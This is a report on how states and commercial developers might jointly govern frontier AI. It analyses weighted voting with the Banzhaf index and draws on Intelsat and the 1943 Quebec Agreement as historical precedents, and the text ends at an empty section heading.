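# Joint governance of frontier AI by states and commercial developers

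## What sharing control between states and a developer involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models and make most of the decisions about what to train and whom to sell it to. Under joint governance, such a company and a group of states would oversee the models together. Proposals range from a treaty organisation with voting member states to an American-led forum. All of them have to deal with states and companies controlling very different things at the start.

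### Who holds what

A model's developer, the company that trains it, has the model itself, the staff who understand it and the knowledge needed to build the next one. A model is a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. A government without the file has to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do, or ask permission to test it.

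The home state is the state whose law binds the developer, usually the United States. It can demand information, forbid exports and, at the extreme, take over the company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* ranks a private company's AI project as the least likely to become a de facto world government, because the company's government has far more hard power from the start, can monitor the company, and can seize it or threaten to. A deal between a developer and foreign governments therefore holds only as far as the home state allows, even if the home state never signed it.

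Other states' contributions vary widely. Some have money, and some have a place in the chip supply chain, which a few have already used. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that Japan and the Netherlands had joined the United States in export controls (legal limits on supplying a technology abroad) on certain AI chips and chip-making equipment for China. Forethought considers other states using their place in the supply chain against the leading AI country, by threatening to withhold essential components unless they get the model weights.

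*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate a model at its creation, but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over deployment and what developers must demonstrate. The extent of that leverage is disputed. Leicht, a critic cited in the study, argues that using middle powers' domestic regulation to constrain frontier development was always marginal and has become counterproductive.

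Britain has a government body with the skill to test frontier models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Many states have none of these assets. Those states are still affected by decisions about frontier models, but they have no representation unless somebody gives them a seat.

### Why share control, and why not

The most common argument for sharing control is that it limits the concentration of power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) identifies only three candidates to build the most advanced AI: large technology companies, national governments, or a US-led public-private project of allied states. A national project would concentrate power that someone could misuse to undermine democracy. An allied project raises fewer concerns about legitimacy if several democratically accountable governments form it.

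Joint control spreads power among the members of an alliance, but it may weaken the position of countries outside it. Forethought points out that other countries could keep a single leading state in check by threatening war or a chip embargo, and that such threats would work less well against a consortium (a project that several states own or direct together), because a consortium has more hard power.

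Some risks also cross borders. Ho and colleagues give the examples of dangerous chemicals and cyberweapons, where a criminal in one country can use a model from another against targets in a third. National regulation may therefore fail even in the country that adopts it, because people there can use foreign models and be harmed by accidents abroad.

Other states also want access. Ho and colleagues expected the economic benefits of commercial AI to go mainly to developed countries, because many societies that could gain most lack the infrastructure and training. They added, more speculatively, that a share in the technology might persuade states to accept common rules. Dependence is a worry for rich countries too. In 2026, foreign users of American models temporarily lost access to them.

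There are three objections to this. One is that joint decisions are slow, and Ho and colleagues doubted that even a body that only sets standards could keep up with the technology. The delay depends heavily on the voting rule, and the arithmetic below gives a rough idea of its size.

The second worry is theft of the model weights. Every additional site and every additional group with access creates another opportunity to steal them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* ranks an allied project as less secure than a national one but more secure than a corporate one. If that ranking is right, the risk of theft favours nationalising a project over sharing it among allies, but it also favours sharing it over leaving the weights with a company.

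Both the home state and its partners worry about losing sovereignty. The home state gives up sole control over its own industry, and its partners bind themselves to decisions they may have opposed. Some governments reject such an arrangement outright. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that Russia and Iran tried to obstruct the negotiations on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to defend each state's own right to regulate.

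### What the parties can share, and on what terms

"Control" covers at least four things that a developer and a group of states can share separately:

- **Ownership:** who puts up the money, takes the profit and appoints the management. Many states together owned Intelsat, a satellite system that a company ran for them.
- **Rule-making:** who decides what the developer may train and release.
- **Testing:** who examines a model and when. The strongest form is pre-release access, permission to test before customers get the model.
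- **Access to the model:** who may use it, at what price and with which functions switched off.

A state can have one of these without the others. AISI tests American models but owns no part of them. A state that is only a paying customer has access but no say in the rules. Ho and colleagues likewise list developing frontier AI, setting standards, monitoring compliance and distributing access as separate functions and assign them to different institutions.

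States can also take part on different terms. A state with a seat can send a representative to attend, read the papers and speak. A state with a vote has a say in the decision, and one with a veto can block it alone. If a state has a right to be consulted, the others must ask for its view before they decide, but they may ignore it. An informal partner has the weakest position, since it takes part by invitation or custom and cannot enforce anything.

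The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, shows how these rights combine. It uses weighted voting, in which members that contribute more money get more votes. According to *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002), the Executive Board then had 24 directors for well over 170 member countries. The five largest contributors each appointed their own director, and most other members shared one. Italy's director, for example, cast the votes of a group of Mediterranean countries as a single bloc. A small member of such a group formally had votes, but the director cast them and could not split the group's votes if its members disagreed.

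The United States has a veto over the IMF's most important decisions, which need 85 percent of the votes. It held just over 17 percent, and any group of smaller members with the same total could also block a decision. In 1969 the members raised the threshold from 80 to 85 percent so that the United States could reduce its contribution without losing its veto.

### Why votes and influence differ

Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The member with 50 votes can pass a decision with the support of either or both of the others, who have only 50 votes together. Each of the two smaller members can change the outcome only when the largest member is in favour and the other smaller member is against, so the member with 49 votes has no more influence over the outcome than the member with 1.

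The Banzhaf index turns this into a number. Take every possible coalition of members and find the cases in which one member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each such case is a "swing". A member's index is its own swings divided by the swings of all members:

Banzhaf index of member i = (swings of i) ÷ (swings of all members)

Here the winning coalitions are {50, 49}, {50, 1} and {50, 49, 1}. The largest member is indispensable in all three, so it has three swings. The other two have one swing each, because each is indispensable only when it votes with the largest member alone. When all three vote in favour, the decision would still pass if either of the smaller members left. With five swings in total, the members' indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

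The index is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published on it in 1965. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) show in *Voting Power Measurement* that the British scientist Lionel Penrose had worked out essentially the same measure in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind, but almost everybody forgot about it.

A member may even have a vote that can never change the outcome. From 1958 until its first enlargement, the European Economic Community gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with 12 needed for a decision, as Leech sets out in another paper. The other five members all had an even number of votes, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power*, a post on a mathematics blog, puts the index at 5/21 for each large state, 1/7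 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg.

Voting weight and power can also move in opposite directions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites a 1980 finding that a proposed change to the IMF's articles would cut 38 countries' voting weight but raise their Banzhaf power.

The threshold matters as much as the weights. This table keeps the votes at 50, 49 and 1 and changes only the number needed to pass a decision. The last two columns use measures that the sociologist James Coleman devised and Leech applied to the IMF.

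| Votes needed | Banzhaf index (50, 49, 1) | Share of the 8 possible vote outcomes that pass | Share of failing outcomes that the largest member could turn into a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 3/8 | 3/5 |
| 85 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2/8 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/7 |

At a threshold of 85, the smallest member has no influence and the member with 49 has as much as the largest. The largest member has a veto in every row, so a higher threshold only reduces its ability to get things done. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the talks that created the IMF, made a similar complaint about the American plan in 1943, warning that a supermajority would limit American power to change things as much as it increased American power to stop them. The United States did gain something in return, because with 17 percent of the votes it needs a high threshold to have a veto.

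Leech sided with Keynes and recommended simple majorities for every IMF decision. Higher thresholds make proposals harder to pass. Unanimity is the extreme case, since among ten members only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of yes and no votes passes a proposal. But Leech also accepted that some constitutions make decisions difficult on purpose, to protect minorities. For a frontier model, the effect of a high threshold depends heavily on what happens when a vote fails. Disagreement among the members keeps the model in the laboratory if the threshold applies to releasing it, but allows the release to go ahead if the threshold applies to halting it.

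The Banzhaf index ignores alliances because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. If the members with 50 and 1 always vote together, the member with 49 never matters, whatever its index. Critics have attacked power indices on these grounds, and Leech replied that the indices are tools for designing institutions, not for predicting behaviour. That seems a fair defence, but the behaviour still has to be explained some other way.

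### Informal governance

The IMF hardly ever votes. Leech thought votes still mattered, because members bargain knowing who would win one. The political scientist Randall Stone is more sceptical. In *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013), he argued that where an organisation never assembles a minimum winning majority, models of majority voting show little about how much powerful countries influence it, or where their influence stops.

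His alternative begins with three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for instance by lobbying the organisation's head or shaping its agenda. Structural power comes from having an attractive option outside the organisation that would hurt the other members if the state used it. A state with structural power cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that badly damages its interests, because everyone knows it could leave.

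Stone describes the result as an unwritten bargain. In ordinary times, the powerful state follows the formal rules, and weaker members get a larger share of formal control than their strength would justify. When its interests are strongly at stake, the powerful state overrides the rules and the others let it. *Controlling Institutions* (2011), his book on the theory, concludes that informal mechanisms exist mainly to serve powerful states, while formal rules generally protect weaker ones.

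Stone's evidence comes largely from lending. *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* uses the Fund's own records of the conditions it attaches to loans. American influence limited those conditions only for borrowers that were important and also vulnerable enough to call on their influence in Washington. For ordinary countries in ordinary circumstances, the IMF had broad authority to decide.

If a powerful state overrides an institution's rules too often, the weaker members have no reason to stay. *Controlling Institutions* gives two examples of American dominance: the United States pushed the UN Security Council aside when the Council failed to support its policies in Iraq and the former Yugoslavia, and the IMF followed American preferences so closely that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. An institution's design can also discourage interference. Stone expects less of it where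 judges decide by published legal reasoning, and more where an executive has wide discretion.

Not everyone accepts that power explains so much. Kleine's study of European Union legislation, in Stone's 2013 collection, found that informal practice there grew out of the need to accommodate governments with political trouble at home. But Stone's theory predicts the most informality where power is very unequal and the leading state's interests change quickly, and frontier AI fits that description fairly well. A partner in a joint AI project would want to know both how the voting rules work and what the home state could do if it disliked the result.

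Stone's theory is about states, not companies such as AI developers. Natorski examined whether the presence of companies in AI diplomacy has changed who decides. He studied bodies including the G7, the OECD and the United Nations up to mid-2025, and found that states remained the decisive actors at each stage. Governments put AI on the agenda, negotiated the final texts, and kept responsibility for carrying out what they had agreed. Some negotiations were held in private. For example, the Council of Europe consulted companies and civil society on its AI convention, but excluded observers from the most sensitive talks at the request of the United States. At the Seoul summit of 2024, companies signed their own pledge, separate from the declarations of leaders and ministers.

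Natorski's evidence is solid, but it mostly covers non-binding commitments between governments. Deciding the wording of a declaration is much easier than deciding what a developer does with a model that only its own staff can run. He leaves open how far companies shape what governments want, and whether those companies could build a lasting framework at the edge of state authority while competing for the same customers.

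## Intelsat: a satellite system owned by many states and run by a company

Intelsat was an organisation through which governments and telephone operators jointly owned a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States and its allies set it up in 1964, and for the first 15 years an American company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), managed the network. Intelsat's members put up money, approved contracts and voted on which satellites to build, whereas most of the AI diplomacy that Natorski studied produced declarations.

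### Why the United States wanted partners

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, traces Intelsat to the space race. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. The Soviet Union was ahead in crewed flight, but the United States led in communications satellites. The next month, Kennedy announced plans to Congress for a moon landing and a global satellite network.

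A private network would probably have been quicker. AT&T, the telephone company that carried almost all international calls from the United States, had told the American regulator in 1960 that it planned to build one. But most of AT&T's traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and the government wanted to reach developing countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. AT&T was also working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. The armed forces preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. A general dislike of monopoly also counted against AT&T's plan.

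Officials disagreed over whether the new system should be public or private. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 provided for a private company, Comsat, with some state influence. Telecommunications carriers took half of its shares and the general public took the other half. The carriers and the public each had six of the 15 directors, and the President appointed the other three. The company began on 1 February 1963, according to its anniversary booklet (COMSAT 1978).

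The decision to share was controversial in the United States. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American side in the Intelsat talks, recalled that several senators held up the bill for much of a summer because they wanted the country to keep its technology and lease circuits to everyone else (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985).

Forethought stresses that no foreign government forced the Americans to share. They committed to an international system before they had consulted anyone abroad or had a serious plan for one. They did need other countries to host ground stations. They also needed foreign support to get radio frequencies, because the international body that allocated them gave every country one vote.

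### Comsat as manager and voter

The 1964 agreement named 19 founding countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and 15 European states. Each government could sign the commercial part itself or choose a telecommunications operator to sign for it, and the United States chose Comsat. The full text, with each country's share, is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

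This gave Comsat two jobs. It cast the American votes on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee, which governed the system, and it managed the system for the committee. As manager, it drafted the budget, recommended the type of satellite, and carried out whatever the committee approved. The committee also had to approve its fee.

The other members had some protection against a manager with so many votes. Comsat needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. Members could inspect its accounts and nominate technicians to help assess designs. They could also use inventions from jointly funded contracts without paying royalties, but only for the system's equipment.

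Two exceptions favoured the Americans. The agreement left rocket technology out of the sharing rule, and it kept in force every contract that Comsat had signed before August 1964. According to Forethought, one of these contracts was for Early Bird, the satellite that opened the system in 1965, so the partners had no vote on choosing it.

Comsat also answered to the US government, so its foreign partners were dealing with both a company and its home state. At talks in Geneva in June 1964, a Soviet delegation worried that the committee might impose harsh terms on countries joining later. The American side replied by stressing the President's authority over the company, according to a telegram in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a collection of documents from 1964 to 1968. A declassified memorandum in the US National Archives recommended that Comsat "be instructed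 to vote against" a European proposal for a regional satellite system.

### The interim voting rules

Each member's share of the votes equalled its share of the costs, which the negotiators set from estimates of international telephone traffic. According to Forethought, domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which raised the American share because of places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The Soviet delegation in Geneva complained that this method took little account of television. Slotten (2015) points out in *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* that Western European countries gained more from weighted voting than most of the world did, and that Britain explicitly took the IMF as its model.

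Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 percent at the start and says it could never fall below 50.5 percent. Those two figures do not fit together. New members could take at most 17 percent of the votes, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room, so 60.1 percent would have fallen to 49.9. The agreement itself gives the United States 61.0 percent, and the 19 listed shares add up to exactly 100 only with that figure. The floor is then:

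61.0 × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6 percent

Someone most likely swapped two digits. The error matters because the committee settled ordinary questions by a simple majority of the votes cast. With 50.6 percent, the United States could always pass an ordinary decision alone, and every other member would score zero on the Banzhaf index. If it had only 49.9 percent, the others could have outvoted it by acting together. Their main safeguard on these questions was the quorum, since the committee could not meet unless members other than the United States with at least 8.5 votes attended.

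Fourteen kinds of decision needed more than a majority, including the type of satellite, the main parts of the budget, the charges to users, large contracts, launches and Comsat's fee. A proposal on any of these needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member, the United States, held. No proposal could reach that total without the United States, so the United States had a veto but also needed allies to pass anything on these matters.

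The table shows which allies would have been enough, using the original shares.

| Members voting with the United States | Votes they add | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| All 15 European members | 30.5 | Yes | Yes |

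Canada, Australia and Japan together were four votes short of 12.5, so the United States needed some European support for an important decision. A united Europe could block one, but Britain, France and West Germany each had more than four votes, so any one of them could have let the decision pass by siding with the United States and the three non-European allies.

The requirement fell to 8.5 votes if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so Europe could delay a decision for two months but could not stop it if those three backed the United States. The rule covered the choice of satellite for the first global network, and budgets, contracts and launches for the early stages of the system. It did not cover later improvements, which Europe could still block.

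Even that power would have faded, because the thresholds were fixed while the founders' shares shrank as countries joined. Once new members held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they and Canada, Australia and Japan could together have supplied the missing support for an important decision. Europe would then have needed allies among the new members to block anything. This assumes that the new members had seats, which was not automatic, since a member with less than 1.5 percent of the votes could get a representative only by joining a group that reached that figure.

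### What the unanimous decisions show

Very few decisions seem to have depended on these numbers. The agreement required the committee to seek unanimity first, and Forethought reports that the committee decided most matters unanimously.

One explanation is that the 12.5-vote rule may have given Europe some influence without anyone having to use it. If the Americans knew that they needed 12.5 more votes, Comsat had a reason to find out what the Europeans would accept before it proposed a satellite or a contract. Leech made the same argument about the IMF.

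But unanimity would also be likely if the weaker members had given up. A country that is sure to lose has little reason to force a vote and annoy the manager of the system, especially when it wants contracts for its own industry. On ordinary questions, where the United States could win alone, the other members' agreement is weak evidence that they had any influence. Many questions may also have been technical ones on which nobody disagreed.

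The share of unanimous decisions cannot distinguish between these explanations. A better test would compare what Comsat first wanted with what the committee adopted, and look for changes that the Americans resisted. The memorandum about instructing Comsat suggests that at least one American official thought a vote was worth controlling. But the clearest changes against American wishes came from negotiations about the rules, where the committee's voting shares did not decide the outcome.

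### How the partners won better terms

Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. A position paper for talks in Rome in February 1964, also in the State Department collection, advised that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system". The paper predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the temporary one. They made roughly that deal, in which the United States got control when the important technical choices were due and the others got a promise of renegotiation.

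Under the promise, the committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. Membership had to be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and all members had to have a chance to help decide general policy. But the interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so a failed conference would have left the Americans in control.

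The Europeans had also learned to bargain as a group. In early 1964 Comsat wanted to deal with each country separately, and the State Department proposed bilateral talks. The European conference replied that its members were "determined to negotiate in common". A British official told the Americans that the British and French governments saw an enormous political stake in this unity. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, according to Forethought, but they lacked the technology. They could still slow down the US government, which wanted a quick agreement. The Americans insisted on bringing Canada, Japan and Australia into the talks as a counterweight.

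European objections had some influence even before anyone had a vote. In 1964 the Pentagon was discussing a plan to use about half of the commercial system's capacity for American military and government communications. Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join such a system, and European governments called the plan a "political non-starter". The President's telecommunications adviser warned that it might drive other countries away. The armed forces eventually set up separate systems, but European objections were not the only reason. A powerful congressman and many American technical experts also opposed the shared design.

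Talks on the permanent agreement opened in Washington in February 1969. The first head of the American delegation hoped to finish in one meeting, but the talks took 27 months. Washburn told the COMSAT History Project that the central issue was how far the Americans would let an organisation they dominated become international.

In 1970 Japan and Australia put together a package of compromises that became the basis of the new treaty, which Washburn called the major breakthrough. The Americans had brought in both countries, along with a third, to balance Europe, and their votes had helped make the 60-day rule work. In the renegotiation, however, they helped write the terms that ended American control. A second, smaller package settled most of the remaining disputes in the spring of 1971.

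The United States could have kept the interim rules by refusing to agree. Washburn's explanation for why it gave up so much was that Comsat's managers saw the change as inevitable. Membership had grown from 69 to 79 during the talks, and the American share of traffic was going to fall as other countries' use grew faster. But Washburn thought Comsat's chairman took the result almost as a personal defeat. Washburn negotiated the agreement and was proud of it, so his account may make the concessions look smoother than they were.

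The United States still had strong leverage outside the voting rules because nobody in Western Europe had a rocket that could launch a communications satellite. A memorandum in the National Archives, from about the end of 1968, called launch services the one area where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat. It argued against launching any country's communications satellite unless its use was consistent with Intelsat's objectives. In Stone's terms, this leverage was structural power, and it lasted until Europe developed its own launcher, Ariane, in 1979.

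### The permanent agreement

The new treaty opened for signature in August 1971 and came into force on 12 February 1973. It needed approval from two thirds of the interim members, together holding two thirds of the investment shares. The United States held more than half of the shares, so it could have blocked the treaty, but it needed more than a few rich allies to bring it into force.

| | Interim rules, 1964 | Permanent rules, 1973 |
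|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0 percent at first, at least 50.6 percent | No more than 40 percent |
| Body with one vote per state | None | Assembly of Parties |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Regional satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The Assembly's equal votes were a gain for small states, but a Board of Governors, with seats based on investment shares, managed the system from day to day. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) barred each body from interfering with the powers of the others, so a majority of states in the Assembly could not take over a decision that belonged to the Board.

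Comsat also kept a larger role than the table shows. During the six-year contract, it ran almost everything except finance and some administration. After that, Intelsat's own executive was supposed to contract out operating work as far as practicable, and Washburn expected this to keep Comsat involved for a long time.

Negotiators argued for weeks over regional systems. The Europeans wanted the right to build their own, while the Americans wanted a single global system. Under the compromise, a country planning a separate system had to submit its plan to Intelsat, whose Assembly would judge whether the system would cause "significant economic harm". The members could not agree to make that finding binding, so it was only a recommendation.

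By 1985 the right to partly leave the common system, which Europe had won, also suited the United States, Intelsat's strongest member. The US regulator had approved private American satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, which by then had 110 member countries. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if all the other members objected, because the treaty had no sanctions.

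### What developing countries gained

The Americans had deliberately kept developing countries out of the first negotiations. Forethought gives three reasons: the Americans expected those countries to want one vote per state, feared that the Soviet Union would use a UN negotiation to cause delay, and wanted to deal directly with the European governments, from which they expected most of the opposition. Under the interim agreement, the committee set the financial terms for countries that joined later, and those countries together could hold no more than 17 percent of the votes.

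Countries that joined late still benefited, even though the founders had paid for the experimental stage and taken the risk that it would fail. By the 1969 conference, most members had joined after 1964, and these later members used their numbers to press for a say in policy. They gained an equal vote in the Assembly and a way to share seats on the Board. Washburn thought they felt fairly well represented at the end, though he had negotiated for the other side.

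The price rule may have been worth more to small states than their votes. The 1971 treaty required Intelsat to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. When competition later forced prices down in rich countries, Intelsat had to cut them in poor countries too, where Forethought thinks they would otherwise have been much higher. Because the rule was in the treaty, small states did not have to win a vote each year to benefit from it.

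The same rule made Intelsat less attractive to rich countries, which could also use fibre-optic cables and other satellites. The end of the Cold War also weakened the American reason for supporting it. Before Intelsat became a private company in 2001, a U.S. Senate report argued that one competitor in a mature market should no longer have the privileges of an intergovernmental body.

The states that once owned the satellites now oversee the company's public-service obligations through an intergovernmental body, ITSO, whose position is much weaker than the old committee's. ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining all TORS* (2026) considers its future relationship with an expected combination of Intelsat and the satellite operator SES, and ways to ensure that the company pays at least the minimum funding ITSO needs.

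### How far the comparison with AI holds

Forethought offers Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Discussions of a joint project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a better comparison in one respect, because AGI would mainly have commercial uses, as communications satellites did.

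Forethought mainly argues that Intelsat worked. It reached global coverage in 1969, five years after the interim agreement, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its voting rules gave the United States enough control to make joining worthwhile, while also benefiting its allies. Negotiators reached an agreement within two years of the 1962 Act by starting with a few countries and leaving the hardest questions for later. The United States also used the project to steer the technology towards geostationary satellites, and Forethought suggests that a joint AI project could similarly favour safer kinds of AI.

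Intelsat shows that a leading state may accept weighted voting and later give up its majority. But it is a single case, and the United States gave up its majority when it expected its lead to shrink anyway. Forethought concedes that a government expecting its dominance in AI to grow would have less reason to do the same. Its partners would also have less reason to believe a promise to renegotiate. MacAskill and Hadshar do not argue that a joint project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN.

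Military use is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for satellites. Armed forces could run their own satellites and leave the commercial system to Intelsat, but the same general AI model may be useful for office work, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks. Even Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from military systems because of American export controls. Forethought suggests keeping the membership small, perhaps limiting it to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This would make secrets easier to share, but it would leave out Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them. Forethought itself counts on dependence on these companies to improve the allies' bargaining position.

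An AI project that copied Intelsat's rule on sharing technical information would also give away much more than Intelsat did. Intelsat could share satellite designs fairly freely because a country with the drawings still needed factories, ground stations and a rocket, and the United States kept its rocket technology to itself. Anyone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computing power to run them. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a few founders, and more limited access to members who join later. That would reduce the risk of theft, but the later members would have to trust the founders' account of what the model can do.

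Comsat may be the hardest part of Intelsat to copy. The American government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American rocket. It created Comsat by law, before the company had a satellite or a customer, and gave it the job of working with other countries. AT&T had plans for a rival network, but Congress acted before AT&T could build it.

Today's AI developers already own their models and have investors and paying customers. A government that wanted one of them to take on Comsat's role would have to buy it, compel it or offer it terms it preferred to independence. There are also several such companies, whereas Intelsat began with a single manager. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as AI becomes more expensive and more important militarily, but it accepts that governments' late start could make a joint project harder to set up and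 run unless they can hire the expertise quickly.

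## The Quebec Agreement: how Britain lost its say over the atomic bomb

In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which joined Britain's atomic research to the much larger American bomb project. Under it, the United States needed Britain's consent to use the bomb against another country. The agreement was secret and had no voting rule, unlike the published agreement that gave Intelsat's members fixed voting shares two decades later. Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948. By then, an American law had stopped most of the information sharing between the two countries.

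### How Britain lost its lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, rather than the tons scientists had expected. A British government panel, the MAUD Committee, reported in the summer of 1941 that a bomb was feasible but very expensive, and Churchill became the first national leader to approve a programme to build one.

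In October 1941 Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their atomic work or even run it jointly. According to Villa's *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943*, the envoy who carried the letter offered to have the US government pay for research and development. Churchill took two months to send a cool, non-committal answer. Lee's *Crucial?* (2022) counts this among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with the Americans.

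Villa argues that the British did not want to share such a powerful weapon. The Americans guessed this because they had obtained a draft of the MAUD report that suggested Britain might keep control by leaving them out. The historian Andrew Brown also blames an imperial outlook that kept the British from seeing the economic realities.

The British lead lasted less than a year. The United States entered the war in December 1941 and put far more money and people into its project than Britain could. In June 1942 Churchill proposed pooling everything on equal terms, but Roosevelt was no longer interested. The next month John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, warned Churchill that the work was "a dwindling asset".

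American officials also distrusted British motives. Wallace Akers, who directed the British project, code-named Tube Alloys, came from the chemical company ICI. The Americans suspected that he and his ICI colleagues wanted American knowledge to build a profitable nuclear industry after the war. Churchill's advisers denied this and said Britain wanted the information because it intended to have its own bomb.

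In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to limit the exchange with Britain to information that Britain could use during the war. The Americans stopped sharing their work on plutonium, heavy water and bomb design. Britain stopped sending scientists in retaliation, and the Americans then cut off the exchange altogether. British officials estimated that, without American help, a plant to separate uranium could cost up to £50 million and the bomb programme would need about 20,000 workers in the middle of a war. The officials unanimously advised another attempt at cooperation.

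By March 1943 the Americans had decided that a few British scientists would be worth having, but Churchill's best bargaining asset was his support for an invasion of France, which the Americans badly wanted. In Villa's account of the Quebec deal, Churchill accepted the American timetable for Normandy and gave up some of Britain's commercial rights, and in return Roosevelt let Britain back into the atomic project. Lee also describes a trade, but says that Churchill conceded American command of the landings.

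### The clauses

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Atomic Archive reproduces in full, Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. This veto was mutual, but only the United States was building a bomb, so in practice it restricted only the Americans. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, found the veto the only troubling part of the agreement.

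Neither country could give information to a third party unless the other agreed. That protected the secret, but it also prevented Britain from using its knowledge to bargain with anyone else.

Under the commercial clause, the President would set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war, because the United States was bearing most of the cost. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President considered "fair and just". The clause gave Britain no means of appeal. It dealt with the American suspicion of Akers, and Churchill thought it a concession worth making for the knowledge needed to build a British bomb.

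The agreement also set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The committee was to agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant. The agreement set no voting rule and left the committee under the control of the governments, so the number of seats each country held is a poor guide to its power there. The committee met only eight times in its first two years.

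The committee's members and their immediate advisers were entitled to all information about the project. Scientists in the two countries who were working on the same part of the research could exchange results freely. The agreement left the exchange of information on the design and operation of large plants to whatever special arrangements the committee approved. This was a serious gap, because the plants were what Britain would most need to copy. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, used the loose wording to compartmentalize information. When Britain and Canada planned a reactor in Canada, the Americans agreed to supply heavy water for it but withheld information on the chemistry of plutonium.

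### Canada's seat

UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943), an official treaty record, lists only Britain and the United States as parties, but it names C. D. Howe, Canada's Minister of Munitions and Supply, as a member of the committee.

Churchill had arranged Canada's seat. In a letter of 11 August 1943 (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943), he told the Canadian Prime Minister, Mackenzie King, that Canada's part in the project justified one and that he would ask Roosevelt to invite Howe. On the day of the signing, he sent King a copy of the agreement and reported that Roosevelt had accepted, according to the Centre's catalogue. Canada could therefore help decide the programme of work, but it had no right to be consulted before anyone used the bomb or passed on its secrets.

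Canada's uranium explains its seat less well than it first appears to. Howe told his cabinet colleagues in January 1944 that Canada was the world's main source, but Villa shows that he was wrong. By December 1943 the Belgian Congo had produced 6,500 tons of ore, Colorado 2,000 and Canada 690. Losing all Canadian deliveries would have reduced the American supply by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The Canadian government also lacked firm control of the ore. Eldorado, the company that mined it, had nearly $700,000 in debts and had almost shut down before the war, so it was glad to take American orders. Ottawa had hoped to buy the company quietly in 1942 but had to expropriate its shares in 1944.

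Villa gives more weight to politics. The British hoped Canada would help them balance the Americans, while the Americans expected Canada's support on postwar control of atomic energy. Towards the end of the war, Stimson told the President that Canada would side with the United States in any serious dispute. It did so in 1946, when the Canadian member of the committee backed American objections to a British plan for continued cooperation.

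### What happened to the promises

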